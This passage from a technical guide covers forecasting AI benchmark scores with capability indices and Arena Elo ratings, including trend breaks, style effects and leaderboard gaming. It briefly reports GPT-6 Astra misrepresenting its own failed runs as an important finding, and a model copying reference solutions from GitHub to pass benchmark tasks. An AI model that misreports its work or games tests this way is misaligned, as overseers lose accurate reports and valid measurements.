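Ho and colleagues also tested how this approach would have done at the start of September 2024. A line through the frontier models released by then was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that raised the frontier after that was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had deliberately picked the least favourable date, just before the first reasoning models arrived, so this single test is a poor guide to the method's usual error and better evidence of what happens when developers find a new way to improve their models.

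A small error on the index can still be a large error on a benchmark. On the invented benchmark from the table, forecasting GPT-5's capability 0.2 units too low would have meant predicting a score of 45% instead of 65%. As with PC-1, anyone repeating the backtest should re-estimate the index from scores published before the cut-off, because the values for existing models shift. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's index value was 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.1 in the September 2026 data.

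Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the whole series and found that the bend fit best in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the doubling they required for a detection. Even a result that passes this threshold may be a false positive. In simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure still detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions.

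Other evidence makes the acceleration more credible. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and again found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, though it warned that the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived.

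The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. This benchmark gives a model unusual machine-learning tasks and five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success on tasks, has not focused on such settings. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. If the training focus explains the exception, a forecaster should not assume that a benchmark far from what developers train for will follow the faster trend.

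In the most recent analysis, which uses data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten non-reasoning models that set records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When the first reasoning models appeared in mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was already at 137.3, almost 5 points above the other.

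A jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth may explain why earlier analyses placed the break in the spring, months before any reasoning model came out. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit that joins two straight segments at a single bend cannot represent a sudden jump, so it has to start the steeper segment early to reach the later models. This could make the jump look like a gradual acceleration. A forecaster who expects another change of method should therefore allow for a sudden gain as well as a steeper slope.

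The reasoning line reaches 168.8 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0, and about 183 in early December 2027 if extended. Epoch AI calculates the interval by resampling the data and refitting the index and the trend 500 times, then adding the scatter of individual models around the line. The interval applies to a model that sets a new record on that date, but the best model available then may be months old. On 1 September 2026, for example, the line had reached about 165, but the record was still 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June.

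The first major model released after that data scored close to the line. Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the line gives 165.3 for early September and 167.2 for late October. Predicting one model's score a few weeks ahead is only a small success, especially in a period when nothing fundamental seems to have changed.

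The intervals account for noise around an existing trend but not for a change in the trend itself. In mid-December 2024, the upper end of the interval for the non-reasoning line was 139.2, and o1, which OpenAI released that month, scored 142.7. The line was fitted using data that included non-reasoning models released after that date, so a forecaster working in September 2024 would have had less information. A forecast a year ahead probably needs a wider interval than the current one, especially at the upper end.

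### Where one scale mispredicts

Models have particular strengths that a single capability number can't capture, because it predicts the same ranking on every benchmark, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues found that the equation predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more effort into coding and Google DeepMind into multimodal tasks.

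These misses are a particular problem when forecasting the best score. The fitted curve describes a typical model at each capability level, but the record on a coding benchmark will usually belong to a model that is unusually good at coding for its overall capability. Suppose two models share the top index score, and one scores 6 points above the curve while the other scores 6 points below it. The record is then 6 points above the prediction, although the curve is right on average. A forecaster can correct for this by checking how far above the curve past record holders were. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores directly may work better when it depends on abilities that the index does not capture well.

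For Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran PCA on the ECI data, using only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. He filled in each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. Filling in scores from similar models may have made this component look stronger than it is.

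The second component had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". He compared its size with that of components from random data of the same shape and found it borderline significant. The statistical evidence for the component is therefore weak on its own, but the component fits both the misses on SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's known interest in coding agents.

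Burnham uses this to distinguish two explanations for the large first component. Models might have one underlying ability that makes them better at everything as it improves, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the forecasts could differ. Under the second explanation, scores on a benchmark rise with the index only as long as developers keep working on the skills that benchmark tests. Burnham considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the second explanation.

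The newest models show the same specialisation. Epoch AI now also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. At 14 points a year, 3 points corresponds to two or three months of progress. The software version is the more natural intermediate variable for forecasting FrontierCode, but it uses fewer benchmarks and so averages out less noise.

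The single scale fails more clearly when it includes people. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. In the equation, a higher score on any benchmark implies a higher C. Whatever the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, people would therefore need a higher C than these models to fit the puzzle scores and a lower C to fit the GPQA scores.

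A 2026 Bayesian version of the index deals with this by giving every model and every group of people four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering benchmarks. Each benchmark draws on these abilities to different degrees. This version predicted held-out scores far better than a version with a single ability did. But only about 6% of its table had scores, and repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities until the method also assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

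The extra abilities also make forecasting harder, since each one needs its own trend. The trend for older question-answering benchmarks would have almost no recent data, because hardly anyone runs them on frontier models now. A forecaster who cares about one benchmark may do better with a single trend in the ability it mostly tests.

A model with a high index score may also be unable to do work that benchmarks do not cover. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the same criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, which agrees with their similar ECI scores.

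Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee. ECI ranks models against one another, and no ECI score marks the point at which a model can do a given job.

The errors in the October round suggest that the index might not capture judgement on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that require judgement. Benchmark designers favour clearly defined tasks because they are easy to grade.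 A high index score is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

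## Using human preference ratings as the capability number

The indices described so far depend on benchmarks, most of which contain tasks with easily checked answers. Arena uses human preferences instead. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the answer they prefer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Arena combines the votes into one rating per model, which most people call an Elo rating, after the system for ranking chess players.

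### From votes to ratings

The calculation uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from pairwise results. Each AI model has a strength β, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference in strength:

> P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Here σ is the logistic curve again. Maximum likelihood picks the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. In practice, this is a logistic regression with one row per vote and one column per AI model. Each row has +1 for model A, −1 for model B and 0 for the rest. Some analysts count a tie as half a win for each side, and others drop it. A last step converts the strengths to the Elo scale:

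> rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

One unit of β is therefore worth about 174 points. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. A's odds of winning are 64/36 = 1.78, the difference in β is ln 1.78 = 0.575, and A leads by 100 points. If B also leads C by 100 points, the odds multiply to 3.16, so A should win 76% of votes against C even if nobody has compared the two. This inference needs a chain of comparisons between A and C, made by similar voters on similar prompts.

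Some papers multiply β by 400 without dividing by ln 10, which changes what a lead means:

| Lead in points | Expected wins, standard scale | Expected wins, without ln 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 64% | 56% |
| 200 | 76% | 62% |
| 400 | 91% | 73% |

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives a win probability of 0.53 for a 50-point lead on Arena's site, which matches the last column. On the standard scale, the probability would be 0.57.

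Ratings also contain sampling noise. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. With a thousand votes, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or 22 rating points. Individual votes are also hard to reproduce. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) judged 200 prompts themselves and compared their choices with the original voters'. Agreement was only 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

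### The case for Elo

The main advantage of preference ratings is that they cover many models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new text ratings almost every week, for models from GPT-6 Astra down to small open-weight ones such as Granite 4.2 3B. A forecaster can look up these ratings without running any benchmarks, and they don't depend on each developer's choice of benchmark prompts and tools. In the Apollo Research study, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their published forecasts for this reason, even though PC-1 had slightly smaller errors in their backtest.

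Elo also has no fixed ceiling. PC-1 stops rising once models saturate its benchmarks, but a model that wins 64% of votes against the current leader gets a rating 100 points higher, however good the leader already is.

However, voters can only reward differences they notice. Suppose two models give equally good answers on the 80% of prompts that are easy, so votes split evenly, and the better model wins 90% of the time on the 20% that are hard. It wins 58% overall, which is a lead of 56 Elo points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be 382 points. As models improve, more prompts become easy for all of them, and the same difference in ability on hard problems produces a smaller lead. This may already be happening among the top models. According to Moondra and colleagues, only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site in early May 2026.

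In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, a separate leaderboard for difficult prompts. Arena reports that the leaderboard separates models more sharply, but only 5.5% of prompts qualify, so each rating is based on far fewer votes.

### One pool, one snapshot

As with ECI, the zero point is arbitrary, because only differences between ratings affect the predicted win rates. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI models on ten games, sets the weakest model in each game to 0. Grok 4.20 Reasoning is rated 663 in chess and 418 in checkers, but this does not show it is better at chess, because each scale starts from a different point.

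A zero point that moves over time can distort a trend in the same way. Suppose a site always sets the average rating to 1000 and starts with three models at 900, 1000 and 1100. Each year, it adds one model rated 100 points above the previous best and keeps the old ones. The table shows the best model's rating on the original scale and in the snapshot from its release year.

| Year | Original scale | Snapshot from that year |
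|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 1 | 1200 | 1150 |
| 2 | 1300 | 1200 |
| 3 | 1400 | 1250 |

Each strong new model raises the average, so the site lowers everyone's rating to bring the average back to 1000. A forecaster who records the top rating each year finds a gain of 50 points a year, half the true rate. The points lie on a straight line, so the forecaster can't detect the error from the fit. The line predicts a rating of 1350 for year 5 instead of 1600. If a benchmark score reaches 50% at 1400 on the original scale and x in the logistic curve rises by 1 for every 100 points, the forecast is 38% when it should be 88%.

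The simplest remedy is to take all ratings from one snapshot. If that is impossible, the forecaster can add the same number of points to every rating in one snapshot so that the shared models have the same average rating in both. In the example, each year 1 rating would go up by 50 points. Lushtaku and colleagues link several sets of votes through the only model that appears in all of them, but as with ECI, a link through several shared models is more reliable.

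A constant shift corrects only the zero point. It can't correct changes in the gaps between models' ratings caused by changes in the voters, prompts or statistical method. Pimpale and colleagues therefore interpret a forecast rating of X as a model's standing relative to the models of their time. As with PC-1 and ECI, a backtest should use only ratings from before its cut-off, which here means taking them from an old copy of the leaderboard.

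### What voters reward

People vote partly on presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. They estimated how each answer's formatting, length and language related to winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. Having one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and having a vocabulary one standard deviation more varied was associated with 17% higher odds. These differences are equivalent to about 18 and 27 Elo points.

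Style control tries to remove such effects. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

> P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in bold text + …)

The regression estimates each γ together with the strengths, so β then measures how much voters prefer a model beyond its measured style. Arena publishes style-controlled ratings, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source release of its ranking code, includes the method. (LMArena was the site's name at the time.)

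When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking did not agree better with ECI. One likely reason is that longer answers are sometimes more complete, so controlling for length also removes some information about quality. A forecaster can reasonably use either version, but should not mix them in one trend.

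Voters may also miss errors. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of leaderboards, argues that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalise factual mistakes. In 2025, the site also capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents and large codebases. A model's ability to work on a software project for hours has little effect on votes about short chats.

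### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers could raise their Arena ratings without building more capable models. It covers about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some developers tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one's score. Meta had 27 variants there shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of 2025. Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of 27 will usually be too high.

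The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. That is plausible if the variants' ratings differ only by chance. With 3,000 votes each, the ratings of 50 identical models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest would be about 14 points too high.

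Singh and colleagues also submitted the same Cohere model to the real site twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Part of that gap may also be luck, but more votes would not remove any part that reflects voters' real preferences.

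LMArena argues that a lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is a good thing. This is a fair defence of the site as a measure of what people like, but it is less reassuring for a forecaster, because the version that voters prefer may be no better at fixing software bugs. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, but according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena may have been one "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the version available to users. Anyone who paired that rating with the public version's benchmark scores would have added a false data point to the second link.

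Developers can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. In order of increasing Arena data, the copies had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, and scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. If human voters had produced those win rates, the last copy would have gained about 205 Elo points over the first without scoring higher on MMLU.

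LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result does not show that ratings on the site would rise as much. But such training could plausibly help on the site too, since prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Their finding about retired models has had less attention but matters more for long-term trends. By their count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The prompts also changed over time; for example, the share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. An old model's rating therefore reflects the prompts people sent while it was still receiving votes. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of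 tasks changed altered the ranking of the others.

### Changes to the ratings since 2025

Arena has changed its method several times since the paper appeared:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gives less weight to votes from frequent match-ups; limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes |
| September 2025 | Drops votes from users with anomalous voting patterns; labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its release |
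| November 2025 | Shows each model's rank with the range of ranks consistent with the data; ratings stay the same |
| January 2026 | Applies its vote filters more consistently |
| May 2026 | Adds votes from ordinary chats that the site turned into contests between two models |

The "preliminary" label addresses the luck in private testing, because scores come to depend on votes cast after the developer chose the variant. Developers can still choose the variant that voters like best.

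The May 2026 change is probably the most important for forecasters. The new votes come from longer conversations with harder prompts and more coding, and Arena also added votes of this kind from the previous two months. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so it added a correction for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula. A model's rating can therefore differ between an April and a June snapshot even if the model did not change.

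A single model's scores can also have a break. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

### Whether one ranking fits all voters

Using a single rating assumes that voters broadly agree about which models are better. Moondra and colleagues tested this on about 89,000 decisive Arena votes for 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and separate rankings for languages, language families and types of task. Some models' positions varied widely between these rankings. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

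They conclude that the global ranking is largely misleading, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They report that most votes cancel out, meaning that a vote for A over B has a matching vote for B over A. This is normal for close contests. If A wins 57 votes out of 100, 86 of the 100 cancel out, but voters still prefer A overall. They also report that the global ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes. But a 70% probability requires a lead of 147 points, and Arena tends to pair models with similar ratings.

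Moondra and colleagues found that a set of five rankings accounts for 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. However, a vote counts if any of the five predicts it, so any ranking with large gaps between models would account for every vote when paired with its exact reverse. They also fitted some of the separate rankings to as few as 50 votes, and tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. Rankings for random groups of votes had much smaller gaps between models, so some of the language effect is probably real, provided that the random groups were equally small.

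This is a reason to try Arena's ratings for coding or for English prompts when forecasting an English-language coding benchmark. These ratings are noisier than the overall rating because each category has fewer votes.

### How closely Elo tracks benchmarks

In the 38-model dataset from early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues found an R² of 0.74 between Elo and PC-1 (a correlation of 0.86). Three other studies compare Arena ratings with other measures of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built its own capability scale from benchmark results, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used the composite index from Artificial Analysis, and *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 17 recent models on how well they work in a team. Zilinskas and colleagues provide a similar comparison for French voters. The last column shows how closely each study's measure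 tracked one based on benchmarks.

| Study and measure | Correlation with preference ratings | Correlation with a benchmark measure |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: PC-1 | 0.86 | – |
| *The Price of Intelligence*: own scale | 0.70* (69 models) | 0.93* with ECI (504 models) |
| *AI Revealed Preferences*: Artificial Analysis index | 0.75* (20 models) | 0.97* with GPQA Diamond (20 models) |
| Zilinskas and colleagues: ECI | 0.72* (38 models) | – |
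| *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates*: teamwork score | 0.76 | 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis index |

\* Correlation between ranks.

The newer correlations with preference ratings are all lower than 0.86. A correlation of 0.76 means an R² of 0.58. A narrower range of models would lower the correlations even if Elo were as good a guide to capability as before. If the models in the 2025 dataset had been half as spread out in capability, with the same scatter around the line, R² would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.42. The studies also use different measures, and most report rank correlations, which are not directly comparable with an R².

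The comparisons within each study are more informative. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, one pair of measures has a correlation of 0.97 and the other 0.75 across the same 20 models, so a narrow range of models cannot explain the gap. Scores on current benchmarks correlate much more strongly with one another than with voters' preferences. If a forecaster has both an Arena rating and a benchmark-based index for the same models, the index will therefore probably give the tighter second link.

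The agreement can be much weaker for unusual targets. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measured how often models share and predict the majority's view of everyday statements. Across 24 mostly older models, the correlation with Elo was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.57. The interval is too wide to rule out a relationship, but the result doesn't support using Elo to forecast such a test.

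There is little direct evidence on agentic benchmarks. The teamwork study comes closest, and its results favour the benchmark index. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which uses both users' votes and their behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask the agent to try again. This leaderboard may suit forecasts of agentic benchmarks better than the text ratings. But it has only half a year of history, and Arena has already redefined two of its component scores, one in September and one in October.

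## Fitting the two steps and carrying the error through

The fitting works the same way whether the intermediate variable is PC-1, an ECI score or an Arena rating. In the Apollo Research study, Pimpale and colleagues join a trend line from date or compute to capability, z = cx + d, to a score curve, y = σ(ez + f). The letter e is just the slope of the score curve, not the constant 2.718. As a recipe:

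1. Fix the benchmark's version and the set-up, and decide what the highest possible score is.
2. Pick out the frontier models and fit the trend line to them.
3. Fit the score curve to every model that has both a capability number and a benchmark score, including models far below the frontier.
4. Put the future date (or compute) into the trend line, and put the resulting z into the score curve.
5. Repeat the fits on resampled data to get an interval.

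Suppose that models rated 1300 solve half of a benchmark and that the score curve has a slope of 0.01 per rating point. Suppose also that today's best model is rated 1300 and that the frontier rises by 100 points a year.

| Years from now | Frontier rating | ez + f | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1300 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1400 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 1500 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 1600 | 3 | 95% |

### Same shape, different data

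The trend line in this example is z = 100x + 1300, with x in years, and the score curve is y = σ(0.01z − 13). Substituting one into the other gives σ(0.01(100x + 1300) − 13) = σ(x), which is an ordinary one-step forecast. This substitution always reduces the four constants to two, the yearly slope ec and the date when the trend line reaches the rating that corresponds to 50%. Using more components doesn't change this. Ruan and colleagues show that within one model family, where each component rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, any number of components reduces to a single slope and a single constant. The forecast can take a new shape only if the trend in z is not a single straight line, as with the jump in ECI when reasoning models arrived.

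The intermediate variable can still improve the estimates of these two constants. Suppose the benchmark is a year old and has scores for only four record-setting models, evenly spaced over that year. Each score has noise of 0.3 on the logistic scale, or about 7 percentage points near 50%. A direct fit estimates the yearly slope as 1.0 with a standard error of 0.40.

The ratings go back further. With 12 record-setting models over three years and noise of 20 points per rating, the trend of 100 points a year has a standard error of about 6. If 16 models, record-setting or not, have both a rating and a score, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the slope of the score curve is 0.01 per point, with a standard error of 0.00075. Multiplying the two slopes again gives 1.0 a year, but with a standard error of only 0.10.

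That smaller error assumes that frontier models improve on the benchmark as fast as their ratings imply. If developers concentrate on this kind of task, the true slope might be 1.5 a year. The two-step forecast for two years ahead would then be 88% when the true score is 95%, and collecting more ratings wouldn't fix the error. With these numbers, the two-step method estimates the slope better only if the assumed relation between ratings and benchmark scores biases the slope by less than about 0.39 a year. Backtests can show which error is larger in practice.

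### Which models go into each link

The trend line uses only frontier models because the question is about the best model. Suppose every model released last year was a flagship, but half of this year's are budget versions rated 150 points below the flagships. If the frontier rises by 100 points, the average rises by only 25.

Keeping only record-setting models leaves a small and slightly biased sample. A model whose rating is high by luck sets a record and stays in the data, and it can keep out the next model even if that one is equally good. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* avoids depending on single records by fitting the 98th percentile of scores, using a loss function that penalises underestimates far more than overestimates. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below this boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended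 98%.

This is good evidence that the boundary is stable, but the test covered only compute levels that both the earlier and later models had reached. The method also needed thousands of models, nearly all open-weight. A forecaster with 12 frontier ratings can't estimate a 98th percentile, and the best model will usually be above it anyway.

The score curve uses all models, partly because there are more of them and partly because they cover a wider range of ratings. Noise in the ratings flattens the fitted curve, and the effect is larger when the range is narrow. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 30, the estimated slope is about 8% too low. If the forecaster keeps only models near the frontier and the standard deviation of true ratings falls to 50, the slope is about 26% too low. For models centred on 1300, this would lower the two-year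 forecast from 88% to about 81%. Noise here includes anything that affects the rating but is unrelated to the benchmark, such as a pleasant writing style.

Data from weaker models can make the fitted curve wrong for frontier models. If most of the data come from weaker models whose ratings overstate their problem-solving by 60 points, the curve reaches 50% at a rating near 1360 instead of 1300. A frontier model rated 1300 then gets a forecast of 35% when it should get 50%. One check is to refit the curve on the stronger half of the models and see how much the forecast changes.

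A forecaster who has to pay to run the models can save money by running fewer of them. Ruan and colleagues set a limit on the number of models and searched for the set of model families that would be most informative for the fit. Twelve models chosen this way gave about the same overall accuracy as all 47, and this method worked much better than choosing at random.

### Date or compute

Release date is usually a more practical input than compute because it is public for every released model and most forecasting questions name a date. A forecaster who uses compute also has to predict how much compute the best model will have by that date.

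The missing compute figures are also not missing at random. Costa points out that disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open, so a fit that ignores the gaps will reflect those disclosure patterns. A compute trend for 2026 would have to rely on open-weight models, or on outside estimates for closed ones.

The slope of a line fitted to capability against compute across successive frontier models also includes gains from better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, and would still rise by about 0.3 if training compute stayed the same. Within a family of models trained in the same way, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units, so the remaining 0.25 units a year would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. With that growth in compute, a line through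 successive frontier models would rise by the whole 0.55 units a year, or about 0.84 units for each tenfold increase in compute.

The steeper line is suitable for forecasting future frontier models if algorithms keep improving alongside compute as before. It would greatly overestimate the gain for a developer who trains a model with ten times the compute next month. These numbers are rough because estimates of the yearly gain at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

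Compute figures also need the adjustment for small models trained on more data than is efficient. It usually starts from a formula for the model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error:

> loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + constant

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and compute is roughly 6ND. The forecaster calculates the loss for the actual N and D, then finds the combination that would reach that loss with the least compute.

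For example, suppose that both exponents are 0.3 and that the two fractions are equal in an efficient training run. A model with a quarter of that run's parameters and 16 times its data uses four times its compute. But an efficient run could reach the same loss as this model with only 1.18 times the first run's compute. Without the adjustment, the model would seem to perform poorly for its compute and would pull the trend line down.

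The formula does not cover everything that goes into a model. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, from their compute analysis because the compute spent on the larger model also contributes to the result.

### The ceiling and the floor

The score curve may need a floor g for guessing, as in Sloth, and also a ceiling h:

> y = g + (h − g) × σ(ez + f)

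Without the floor, lucky guesses count as evidence of capability. Pimpale and colleagues assume a ceiling of 1 for most benchmarks but 1.67 for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert baseline that models can exceed. With a ceiling of 1, the curve would approach the expert baseline but never reach it.

Faulty tasks can lower a benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. If no model could solve those 82, the ceiling on the 500-problem benchmark would be about 84%.

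The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Extending that rise for a year on the logistic scale gives about 90% if the ceiling is 100%, and 83% if it is 84%. Neither ceiling is clearly right. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used remembered details of the later software release. Training on published solutions can therefore raise scores above the ceiling for a model that hadn't seen them.

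Estimating the ceiling from the scores rarely solves the problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. Ruan and colleagues let the height of their curve vary only between 0.8 and 1, and the best fit was 1 in most experiments. For a benchmark far from saturation, a fixed ceiling based on an audit of the tasks is probably safer than a fitted one.

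The ceiling also depends on the benchmark's version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best agent solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained. Errors had inflated old scores as well as limiting them. With internet access, one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up when the researchers blocked the site. The 114 lost successes equal almost 16 percentage points on the original benchmark.

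Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems. A forecaster should not fit one curve to scores from before and after such a change.

Adding a constant may not be enough to convert old scores to new ones. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's time horizon and found that a 1% difference on the old version corresponded to about 1.2% on the new one. Detecting half as large a departure from a constant shift would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

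### Benchmarks with only low scores

Forecasts are most fragile when a benchmark is new and every model scores poorly on it. Suppose such a benchmark has 100 tasks and only two models, rated 1200 and 1300, have been run on it. The table uses a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100% and passes exactly through both scores.

| Tasks solved by the two models | Slope per rating point | Rating needed for 50% | Years until 50% |
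|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.011 | 1611 | 3.1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.014 | 1524 | 2.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.004 | 2136 | 8.4 |

If the weaker model solves just one more task, the forecast date moves more than five years later. The same change has little effect when the models score near the middle of the curve. For example, if models rated 1250 and 1350 solve 38 and 62 tasks, the curve reaches 50% at a rating of 1300, and one more task solved by the weaker model shifts that rating by only 2 points.

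When a model solves almost no tasks, solving one more changes its odds of success a lot. Going from 1 to 2 tasks roughly doubles the odds, while going from 38 to 39 raises them by about 4%. An accurate rating trend doesn't solve this problem, because it predicts when models will reach a rating of 1600 but not what they will score on the benchmark at that rating.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show that even unlimited early data without noise may not be enough to determine where an S-shaped curve will level off. They construct curves that match perfectly at first but level off at different heights. Knowing the ceiling removes part of this uncertainty, but the curve may still not be logistic. Assuming a logistic curve gives a definite answer, but they call that certainty spurious.

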